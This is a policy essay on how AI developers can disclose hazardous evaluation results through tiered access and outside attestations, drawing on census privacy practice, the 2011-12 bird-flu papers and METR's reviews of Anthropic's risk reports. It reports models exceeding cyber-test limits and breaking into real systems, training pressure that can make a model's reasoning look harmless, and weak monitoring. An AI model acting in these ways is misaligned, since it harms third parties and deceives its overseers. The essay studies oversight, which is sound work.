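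Publishing the method also works better if users learn about it early. The Bureau asked for comments on its demonstration data and raised ε partly in response, but it had already settled on differential privacy, so users could influence how much noise it added but not whether to add it. The 2026 order gave users even less say. One user, replying to Jarosz in the forum thread *ACS Data Delay*, complained that they had lost many of their usual ways of staying in touch with the Bureau.

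An AI developer could follow the example of the census demonstration data before its next test. In the invented evaluation, it could publish the full table for the earlier, weaker version of the model next to a copy with its proposed redactions, and ask officials and researchers which redactions would stop them from doing their work. Developers release models too often to consult on every report, but they could consult once a year on their redaction rules.

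Separating policy from technique is sound advice in principle. Hart argues that the Bureau's staff long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter, when it was a judgement about how much risk to accept. Developers make the same kind of judgement when they choose a danger threshold, or decide how far a model must beat the experts before its score is too sensitive to publish. A developer that leaves this judgement to its evaluation team and describes the result as a technical finding is open to the same criticism.

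The order also shows how people can misuse the distinction between policy and technical decisions. Its defenders call it a policy decision. Several people at the conference replied that giving priority to accuracy is policy, but forbidding a method is a technical decision for the agency's experts. An elected government at least answers for the Bureau's policy choices. At an AI company, the same executives usually make both kinds of decision, so separating them on paper helps only if someone outside the company can challenge the policy.

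Banning one tool for protecting data tends to mean less data or less protection. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reported this warning from many data experts within days of the order. So far, the evidence is limited to one release that was seven weeks late and officials' expectation that they will lose detail. A ban on noise would do almost no harm to AI reports, but a ban on redaction could do a lot. Developers that could not black out a passage might never write it down, or might stop running the tests most likely to produce awkward results. Laws that restrict redaction therefore also need to specify what a report must contain. California's requirement for a summary does this only loosely.

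The comparison has limits. Census figures divide a fixed number of House seats and large sums of money, so an error that favours one town can leave another with less. Few readers of a model report lose anything so definite when a developer rounds a score. Census users also stood to lose the seemingly exact tables they had received for decades, whereas the public has rarely seen a full set of results from a dangerous-capability evaluation.

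The most important difference is that a developer reports on its own product and the Census Bureau does not. The Bureau's critics accused it of poor judgement, and later accused the government above it of political motives, but the Bureau had no stake in whether a figure was high or low. Even if a developer published its method, consulted its readers and explained its policy choices, those readers would still have good reason to want someone with no stake in the model to look at the hidden figure.

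## Showing different readers different amounts

Suppression, coarsening and noise each give every reader the same version of a result. With tiered access, the developer in the invented evaluation could publish the overall score of 78 out of 180, send the full table to government officials, and let a few specialists read the model's answers that produced the 17.

*The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) compares three ways to release the same dataset. Anyone can download the open version, so all the protection has to come from removing detail. The licensed version keeps somewhat more detail. Researchers apply online and accept a licence to use it, but nobody checks what they publish. In a secure research centre, they work on records from which the agency has removed only direct identifiers, such as names, and staff check every result before it leaves.

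### Inside a research data centre

The United States' secure Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are mostly on college campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* explains how researchers apply to use them. A researcher usually talks to a centre's administrator first, then applies through a website that serves 16 federal statistical agencies and units. At least two subject experts read the proposal, and other staff check its legality and the risk of disclosure. The Bureau decides within 12 weeks, though other agencies that supplied the data may need longer. The project must have a statistical purpose, need data that the public files lack, and benefit the Bureau's work in one of 13 permitted ways.

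Once the Bureau approves the project, the researchers apply for Special Sworn Status, which binds them for life to the same secrecy law as the Bureau's staff. The fingerprinting, background check and interview together take at least three or four months. Foreign nationals can qualify, but every applicant must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years and belong to an American institution. According to *The Researcher Handbook* (Census Bureau, 2026), anyone who discloses confidential information faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

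Researchers work at terminals that have no hard drive and no internet connection. They may not leave with handwritten notes or open the door for a colleague who has forgotten a badge. The Bureau lets some experienced researchers work remotely on certain data, but new researchers have to start in a centre.

An administrator and a disclosure officer must approve every result before it is released, which usually takes about six weeks. Staff keep a running count of what each project has released, so a researcher cannot avoid scrutiny by splitting a large request into small ones. Researchers must also report the size of every "implicit" sample, meaning any group that a reader could isolate by comparing two results. This rule is meant to prevent differencing, and it would have caught the auditor in the earlier example.

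The Census Bureau explained in August that the June ban on noise does not cover outside researchers' reports if they carry a disclaimer. So an economist at one of these centres may be able to publish a local estimate with added noise that the Bureau could not publish itself.

Researchers in a hurry can ask to release only the direction of an effect and whether it is statistically significant. This is usually safe in economics, because a finding that large firms pay more reveals nothing about any particular firm. It would not be safe in the invented evaluation, because "The model beats the experts in domain B at stage 3" gives an attacker nearly as much information as the exact score. A checker could approve releasing the direction only if the domain and stage were left out.

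### The Five Safes

Many agencies plan this kind of access with the Five Safes framework. The UK's Office for National Statistics began it in 2003 with four parts and had added the fifth, "safe data", by 2008. *Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, was the first detailed guide to using it. The table applies the framework to a specialist who wants to check how the developer graded the 17.

| Part | Question | At a research data centre | For the invented evaluation |
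|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | The Bureau approves the purpose | Checking whether the 17 successes are real |
| Safe people | Can the agency trust the users? | Background check, oath, yearly training | A vetted specialist with no stake in the developer |
| Safe settings | Does the place prevent misuse? | No internet, phones or copies | A reading room with the same rules |
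| Safe data | Is the level of detail right? | Only the files the project needs | The 20 answers from that cell, not all 180 |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results reveal a secret? | Staff check every result | "I agreed with 19 of 20 grades in the highest-scoring cell" |

Green and Ritchie stress that these are scales and an agency can relax one control if it tightens another. For example, an open file has no control over people or settings, but it can still be safe if the data contain little detail. Some organisations have misread the framework as a list of five tests to pass. One UK government body calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a label Green and Ritchie consider meaningless.

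The framework helps show which evaluation material belongs in a secure room. A room without phones or printers works well for material too long to memorise, such as a million tax records or the full text of 180 long answers. It adds little protection for a short result, such as the model solving 17 of 20 tasks in domain B at stage 3, because anyone can remember it. Nearly all the protection for such a result comes from choosing readers who will keep quiet.

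### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum proposed a tiered system for biological evaluations in March 2025. The Forum says that eight items may move to another tier depending on the results.

| Tier | Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, scientific field, general methods, participants' background, limitations, full methods and results for public question sets, models tested\*, sample tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\* |
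| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key suppliers, intermediaries | In-depth methods, full threat models\*, detailed results\*, elicitation methods\* |
| Private | The developer, and others who need the information to act, such as national security agencies | Training data, private question sets, specific weaknesses in a model\* |

The audience for an item can shrink or grow. The name of a poorly guarded model may become more private, while details of its weakness can go to more people once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period. Until then, trusted networks may learn that some model has a weakness, but not which model it is or how to exploit the weakness. The Forum would keep full threat models for the most severe dangers mostly private, even from the trusted networks.

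The Forum's experts disagreed most clearly about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish their methods, since readers need them to interpret a score and other researchers need them to reproduce it. Others worried that publishing them would draw attention to dangerous abilities and make misuse easier. The experts didn't agree enough to support publication, so the Forum put these methods in the middle tier, but it suggested that developers might publish the hours they spent on elicitation and general principles such as the use of tools. The middle tier seems a good place for the remaining details, because few people can judge whether a set of prompts was good enough, and a developer could show the prompts to most of them.

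The Canadian guidance published through the AAIMES Network also divides readers into three groups, but different ones. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted actors, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, may get more sensitive material. The model's developer gets detailed findings, including weaknesses, so that it can fix them. This suits an outside tester, who has to decide what to tell the developer. The Forum's tiers also have to work for a developer that tested its own model.

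The bigger difference is that the Forum lists other developers among the trusted parties, while the Canadian guidance does not. The guidance suggests sending jailbreak methods only to parties with an established role in making the model safer, such as its developer or a government institute. A rival might still need to know about a jailbreak that also works on its own model.

### Channels that already exist

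Some of this sharing already happens. The Forum's member companies have signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. A company that finds a new jailbreak can warn the others before attackers try it on those companies' models.

Government evaluators can also share sensitive results privately, and they often produce those results themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, knows which steps in its simulated network attack stopped Claude Mythos Preview, and can tell the developer or other parts of government without publishing them.

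Test designers can also restrict who sees their questions. SecureBio does not publish the questions in its Virology Capabilities Test, but it supplies them to vetted users, who can publish their scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives a result for the 107 text-only questions in the July 2026 version. It leaves out the other 172, which need images, and warns readers not to treat the result as a score for the whole test.

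The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a leak would probably harm the test more than public safety. The same report uses a set of 100 questions on human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. The Five Safes imply that whoever holds those questions should vet users more strictly, because the data are less safe.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

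In 2011 the US government tried to set up tiered access to a dangerous result after scientists had produced it. Two US-funded teams had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its to *Science*. The agency that funded the work did not know how sensitive the results were until the teams submitted the papers, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012).

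The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods or the specific mutations. Its members feared that someone could use these details to start a pandemic. But health officials could also use them to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government therefore promised a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need, in a statement of 20 December 2011 included in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

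That system did not exist. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over publication. The plan therefore needed the journals' consent. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that their editors would not commit until the government explained how genuine researchers would get the details. The security scholar John Steinbruner complained that he and his collaborators had seen the need for such a system about five years earlier, after studying a similar scenario.

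In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They asked who would decide on access to the full versions, by what criteria, and how to keep the details confidential among laboratories worldwide. They concluded that nobody could build a system for controlling access in time. Some also pointed out that the teams had used well-known techniques, so a competent scientist could work out what had been redacted.

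Secrecy also threatened international cooperation. Countries with bird flu had agreed to provide virus samples in return for a share of the benefits of research. Gottron and Shea explain that some might have seen restricted access as a breach of that agreement and stopped sending samples. If the government made security review a condition of funding, American export controls could also apply to the research, and a laboratory might then need a licence to discuss it with a foreign student.

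The board reversed itself in March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), all members supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and they voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. The majority had seen new information and no longer thought the papers would soon help anyone make a virus both highly lethal and contagious through the air, but the minority thought Fouchier's would. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, with the methods and mutations the board had first wanted to withhold.

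Accounts differ on how much the missing system mattered. The board's official reasons were about the risks and benefits of the research. But one member, Ken Berns, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board found it "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international mechanism and no agency would run one. Both explanations are probably partly right. The majority and the minority agreed that the government urgently needed such a mechanism, and the six who voted against publication had no working alternative.

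*Nature* said it would not consider redacting key details or limiting access in future, but the editors of *Science* supported an international system for giving access to people who needed to know. *Science* had a chance to try such a system in 2025, with a paper on how AI-designed proteins could evade DNA suppliers' safety checks. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the journal accepted tiered access to the sensitive data and software. This time, an organisation was willing to manage access before the paper came out. Microsoft paid for an endowment so that IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, could store the material and run the sharing programme permanently.

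An AI developer has some advantages over the flu researchers. It does not need a journal's permission, and a few government institutes and specialist testers could check most safety claims, whereas the flu details were potentially useful to laboratories in many countries. It should still choose the recipients and agree on the rules before it runs the test, because if it starts looking for trustworthy readers after finding the 17, it will probably have to choose between telling everyone and telling nobody.

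### Who gets in, and who decides

A developer that chooses its own trusted readers can choose friendly ones. Statistical agencies have a similar power. Under the Census Bureau's handbook, nobody has a right to an appointment. But the Bureau publishes its criteria and sets itself a deadline, so a rejected applicant can at least dispute the reason. Developers could copy this, except for the Bureau's requirements that a project benefit its own programmes and support its credibility with the public. A developer could use those two requirements to turn away likely critics.

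Tiered access also excludes capable people. The Bureau's rules bar researchers who live abroad or have no American institution behind them. Linking a researcher's own data on individuals to the Bureau's records costs at least $25,000 per dataset. A similar system for AI might exclude independent critics such as Zach Stein-Perlman, who found many of the weaknesses in developers' reports without any special access. Requiring an institution gives the agency someone to hold responsible, but a university or institute could fill that role by sponsoring independent researchers.

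Foreign researchers are harder to accommodate, because developers sell their models worldwide and people in every country bear the risk. Each government institute in the AAIMES Network could vet specialists in its own country and accept the other institutes' decisions. Countries without an institute would have to rely on the public version. As the bird-flu case showed, countries that feel excluded may stop cooperating, and with AI they might not report attacks they have seen.

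Every additional reader could leak the secret. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with 10 readers and 40% with 50. This is a good reason to give each reader only what their work requires, but a weaker reason to tell nobody outside the company, where dozens of employees may already know the result.

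Rival companies are useful readers of details about a new attack, because they have the expertise to understand it and models of their own to protect. They are less suitable as judges of one another's safety claims. A company might exaggerate a competitor's failings, or overlook them in the hope of similar treatment later, and all of them would benefit if the public thought AI was safe. The Forum's network is therefore better suited to passing on warnings than to confirming that a model is below a threshold. To reassure the public, somebody more independent would have to see the withheld material and publish a verdict.

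### What statistical agencies have and AI developers lack

An outside tester who leaks a developer's results has often broken only a contract, although stealing trade secrets can be a crime. A researcher who leaks census records risks prison. Legislators could create a similar penalty for leaking hazardous evaluation results, but the threat of prison could stop a tester from telling anyone that a summary such as "below expert level" is misleading, a danger that the census law largely avoids. Any such law would need an exception for reports to a regulator.

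AI evaluation also lacks a neutral party to check results before release. Disclosure officers at the Census Bureau decide whether a table would expose a firm's data, and they have little reason to care whether the findings make the firm look good. A developer that checks an outside tester's report for hazards is also editing criticism of its own product. An independent reviewer could check the report instead, with the power to remove hazardous details but not unwelcome conclusions.

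Qualified researchers can apply to the research data centres without waiting for an invitation. No comparable system covers withheld AI results across companies, and developers mostly choose their own testers. An exact copy of the statistical system would be too slow for AI. Approval takes up to 12 weeks, clearance takes three or four months and checking the output takes six weeks, which adds up to about eight months, not counting the research. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. An AI version would have to vet researchers in advance so that they could start work as soon as a model was ready.

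A standing process can also close. In June 2026, the SAP Portal's *Applicant User Guide* (2026) said that the national education statistics agency had stopped accepting applications and paused its reviews until further notice, and that the tax service had postponed a research programme. Those agencies were taking part in a system that Congress had called for by law. A company that gave access to its results voluntarily could withdraw it even more easily, perhaps just after a bad result.

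## Outside reviewers who see what the public cannot

An attestation is a public statement in which an outside party that has seen withheld material says what the material supports. In the invented evaluation, a reviewer with the full table could tell the public that "below expert level" is a poor description of the model, without revealing which of the nine cells shows this.

Access alone does not produce an attestation. A company that hears about a jailbreak through the Frontier Model Forum's network sees sensitive findings but tells the public nothing about them. An audit usually goes further than an attestation, because an auditor checks a company's records against an existing standard. Anthropic promises something close to an audit in its scaling policy, under which a third party will check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions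 were right.

Proper audits of those conclusions may not be possible yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Tests for biological and cyber abilities are more developed, but companies rarely set quantitative thresholds for those abilities either. Reviewers therefore have to give an opinion on the evidence, and readers have to decide how much to trust that opinion.

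The STREAM standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of model reports, give them to an independent party such as a government AI institute, and print that party's attestation in the report. It marks the items most likely to need this, but allows it for any detail the developer reasonably believes is better kept from the public. The advice seems sound, although four of the eight authors worked at METR or SecureBio, which both review developers' models and might do the work it recommends.

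### Four questions about redactions

METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in this way. The first was a 2025 report on sabotage, here meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own initiative. Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on four aspects of the redactions. METR's comments are in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

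| Aspect | What METR had to judge | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much | Fairly small cuts, all marked where they occurred, covering training methods, data filtering, differences between models and internal research |
| Justification | Whether the public reasons were right | Yes: the material was open to misuse or commercially sensitive |
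| Balance | Whether the cuts weighed Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's | Yes: publishing the material would have helped transparency or safety little, or harmed them |
| Materiality | Whether any cut affected METR's view of the report's claims | Only some comparisons between models |

The answer on materiality is the most useful to ordinary readers, because they can see that something was redacted but cannot tell whether it was a minor technical setting or the main evidence.

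The comparisons mattered because Anthropic's argument depended partly on Claude Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and on Opus 4.1 being similar to Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had cut. The final public version therefore gave some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It also disclosed that METR had received and considered an estimate of how much more effective computing power went into training Opus 4, but it did not include the estimate itself, which METR could not directly verify.

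METR also saw sample data from earlier tests, evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold, and an internal review by an Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. METR published the list but could not publish the answers.

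METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published review raised 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report by then. The fixes improved the report, but the public could no longer see everything that had been wrong with it.

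### What changed in 2026

METR dealt with that problem in its next review, of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the February and March versions separately and recommended that people read the first review, because it covered the report as Anthropic had originally written it. According to METR (2026), the version it received included five passages that were missing from the public one. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

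METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to finish before a release won't have that evidence. Such evidence would also be less reassuring about biological weapons, since an attacker might need months of laboratory work before doing anything others would notice.

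In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. If METR had published only its agreement, readers would have thought Anthropic's evidence was better than it was.

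That month METR also published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk of AI agents acting without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report opens with a short statement that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies' redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. The wording implies that the companies could keep information out of the report. One such sentence covers the whole report, and any developer or reviewer could copy it.

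The withheld material did matter in the next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could see that something was missing, but not that it made Anthropic's safeguards look worse.

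Jurkovic and colleagues still thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. Their conclusion may therefore not hold for the next model if it is more capable.

In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, both based on much deeper access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for that assessment.

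| | October 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The full report, internal documents, written answers and one staff interview | The internal risk report only | The private risk report, extensive internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
| Anthropic's power over METR's text | Could check it for confidential information | Could redact or veto it | Could redact non-public information |
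| What Anthropic cut from METR's text | Nothing | Nothing | Most of the best evidence in the separate assessment |
| How the withheld evidence affected METR's view | It supported two comparisons between models | It made the monitoring look weaker | It supplied much of the basis for the estimate of Anthropic's speed |

Greater access let METR reach a better-informed conclusion in November, but it did not give the public more evidence, so readers had to take more of the conclusion on trust.

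### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can complain if they think the public version leaves out too much. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

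*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

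One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Whether an outsider had to check the report therefore depended partly on a figure that the public could not see and that Anthropic interpreted itself. METR concluded in November that the models covered by the report had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

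The Trust could have asked for a review anyway, but it had not done so when the August report came out, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's reviews of two sections of the August report followed in October and November.

When a full review takes place, the policy's terms are fairly good. Anthropic must share the report with a reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and it asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. It may withhold material from the reviewer only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. The reviewer answers the same four questions about redactions that METR answered in 2025 and judges whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning.

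Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, such as a model's size, design or cost. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment.

### Biological and cyber results

For weapons and hacking, the closest equivalents are usually reports by outsiders who ran their own tests. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for biological abilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute considers that its own results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for the same model. The institute's statement partly serves as an attestation, because it confirms the developer's conclusion while withholding dangerous details. But the statement is about the institute's own results, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI summarised its results fairly.

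An outsider that runs its own test does not depend on the developer for records. In August 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cyber test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside an independent report on the institute's website. Readers could compare the two accounts, and Anthropic could not have hidden the incident by omitting it from its own report.

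Attestations about a developer's own biological or cyber results may become more common. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. Anthropic said that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some would help malicious people or competitors, and that it wanted outsiders with deep access to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions instead.

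METR's four questions would apply to these results with little change, but the answers would be harder to publish. Anthropic's redactions in 2025 mostly protected training methods, and METR could describe them in general terms without harm. If a biologist wrote that the withheld results in domain B were more worrying than the published ones, an attacker would learn where to look. The statement that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it seemed revealed much less, because it did not identify an exploitable gap.

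A favourable attestation should make readers more confident in a developer's summary only if they have some way of knowing that the reviewer is competent, has seen everything relevant and was free to object.

### Is the reviewer competent?

A reviewer's competence is limited to particular subjects. METR's staff know how to test whether an AI agent can carry out long software tasks, but that would not qualify them to judge whether a model's answer about growing a virus is correct. Anthropic's policy allows it to divide a report among reviewers with different expertise, which makes sense but may leave nobody to judge the overall conclusion. In the invented evaluation, three specialists could each approve the scores for one domain without any of them noticing that "below expert level" is a poor summary of the whole table.

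Reviewers also need to know how test results can mislead. A virologist could confirm that the developer had graded 20 answers correctly and still miss that weak elicitation had lowered the score. This is why the policy requires experience with dangerous-capability evaluations. For biological results, a biologist and an evaluation specialist would probably do better together than either would alone.

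A competent reviewer may still be too small for the job. Gyges (2026) notes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, whereas Anthropic has thousands. This would be a strong objection to METR supervising everything Anthropic does, but reviewing a report takes much less work. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. If four companies each needed three such reviews a year, the work would occupy about seven people. That covers only one subject, however, and reviewers with expertise in biological weapons may be scarcer.

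### Has the reviewer seen everything relevant?

Outsiders can miss evidence that the developer has hidden or has not found. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic how far its training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to make its reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that its answer might be wrong, and revised parts of the report.

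Something similar happened with the cyber incidents of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model had broken into real systems during a test and found three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

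In both cases the developer found a mistake because it had to show its records to an outsider. This is a benefit of review even if nobody reads the attestation. But the cases also show that a reviewer who relies on the developer's account can repeat the errors in it. The October 2026 review, which describes itself as relatively lightweight, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. In 2025 METR had permission to interview employees separately, to check whether their answers matched the company's, but had managed to interview only one by the time it published. That employee's answers were broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

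Anthropic has since widened METR's access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), reports that six METR staff can use internal tools and systems to nearly the same extent as Anthropic's own risk team, and that they have company hardware and a place to work. A reviewer who can search the records can look for things that nobody at the company thought to mention.

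Wider access creates a security risk, because a reviewer who knows several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Keeping hazardous results on the developer's own machines would reduce this risk, but might let the developer see what the reviewer was looking at. A government institute's secure room would avoid both problems.

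### Is the reviewer free to object?

Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that a developer's hidden results contradict its summary. They then see a favourable statement from a reviewer who would have objected to 90% of misleading summaries and 5% of fair ones. The chance of a contradiction falls to about 4%. If the reviewer would have objected to only 20% of misleading summaries, the chance falls only to about 27%, so the statement gives readers very little reassurance.

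METR seems willing to object. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in October it said that the withheld examples weakened the case for Anthropic's monitoring. Readers therefore have more reason to trust METR when it agrees.

But Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed this, and said that they had not changed any conclusions and that Anthropic had redacted nothing. This is reassuring about the published review, but readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic had blocked. Only giving up the veto can remove this doubt, and Anthropic has done so under the new arrangement, according to 春夏冬. In November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information.

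Some confidentiality is unavoidable, since no developer would show its most dangerous results to somebody who was free to publish them. METR considered it reasonable for Anthropic to check the 2025 review for leaks, but had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would not use this check to approve METR's conclusions. A contract should state that the developer may remove only specified kinds of fact. If the two sides disagree about whether a sentence is hazardous, a government institute could decide.

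Payment is another concern. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its reviews, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges counts as payment because the companies sell that use to customers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used most of the free model use Anthropic supplied for the assessment to analyse data. That is more like lending an auditor a desk than paying a fee. Free use for METR's unrelated research would be harder to defend, since METR would otherwise have to buy it.

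Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a RAND programme supported by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the grant-maker expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Even if that is true, donors two steps away seem less likely to affect a review than everyday contact between the people involved. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

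Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic, or who are related to, live with or are in a relationship with anyone who works there. The rule also applies to the reviewers' managers. It does not cover friendship, shared offices or the reviewer's donors. Banning all such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the tests, so disclosure is probably the best remedy for now. Over time, governments could help by training and paying their own reviewers.

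The hardest objection to answer is that the developer can end the arrangement. Gyges compares METR unfavourably with a bank supervisor, whom a bank cannot send away. Anthropic has pledged to work with independent evaluators, and breaking that pledge would attract criticism. But Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A reviewer who expects to need access again next year has an incentive to be gentle this year, and only a legal right of access would remove it. Until reviewers have that right, it would help to have a contract that covers several reports and requires a public explanation if either side ends it early.

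### Why should anyone believe the reviewer?

A committee of the British Parliament has already refused to rely on METR's word alone. On 27 November 2026 its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment of the company's research speed. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

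Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a committee that can read it in private. His argument seems right, at least for commercial secrets. For the results of a weapons test, a committee would do better to appoint one or two specialists to read the withheld part.

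Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, would like evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that people need to trust them less. Outside scientists could then form their own opinions, people could more easily tell which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones. People would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they would not have to trust that it had made every difficult judgement correctly.

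This is good advice for reviews of misaligned behaviour, where much of the evidence is awkward for the company but safe to publish. It works less well for weapons, because the developer often has to withhold the evidence that outsiders would need to check the reviewer. The reviewer can still publish how many answers it checked, how often it disagreed with the developer's grades, who did the work and under what terms. A second reviewer, chosen by someone other than the developer, could check the first one's judgement without publishing any more of the evidence.

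### What a useful attestation says

Suppose the developer in the invented evaluation has published only the totals, 78 out of 180 for the model and 90 for the experts, with the claim that the model performs below expert level. It has also told readers that the test has nine cells of 20 tasks each. A useful attestation might read:

> We saw all nine scores, all 180 answers and the records of how the developer elicited them. The published totals are correct. We regraded the 20 answers in the highest-scoring cell and agreed with 19 of the grades. Having seen the withheld scores, we no longer think "below expert level" is a fair summary, because the model solved more tasks than the experts in three of the nine cells and was far ahead in one of them. The developer has not said publicly which cells these are, for public safety, and we agree with that decision. We did not run the test again, and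 we cannot rule out that better elicitation would have raised the scores. The developer paid us a fixed fee in advance. It could remove hazardous details from this statement but not our opinions, and it removed nothing.

An official learns from this that the summary is misleading and roughly by how much. An attacker also learns that the model is strong somewhere, which is an attention hazard, but would still need five tries on average to find the cell. The last paragraph lets readers judge the reviewer as well as the developer.

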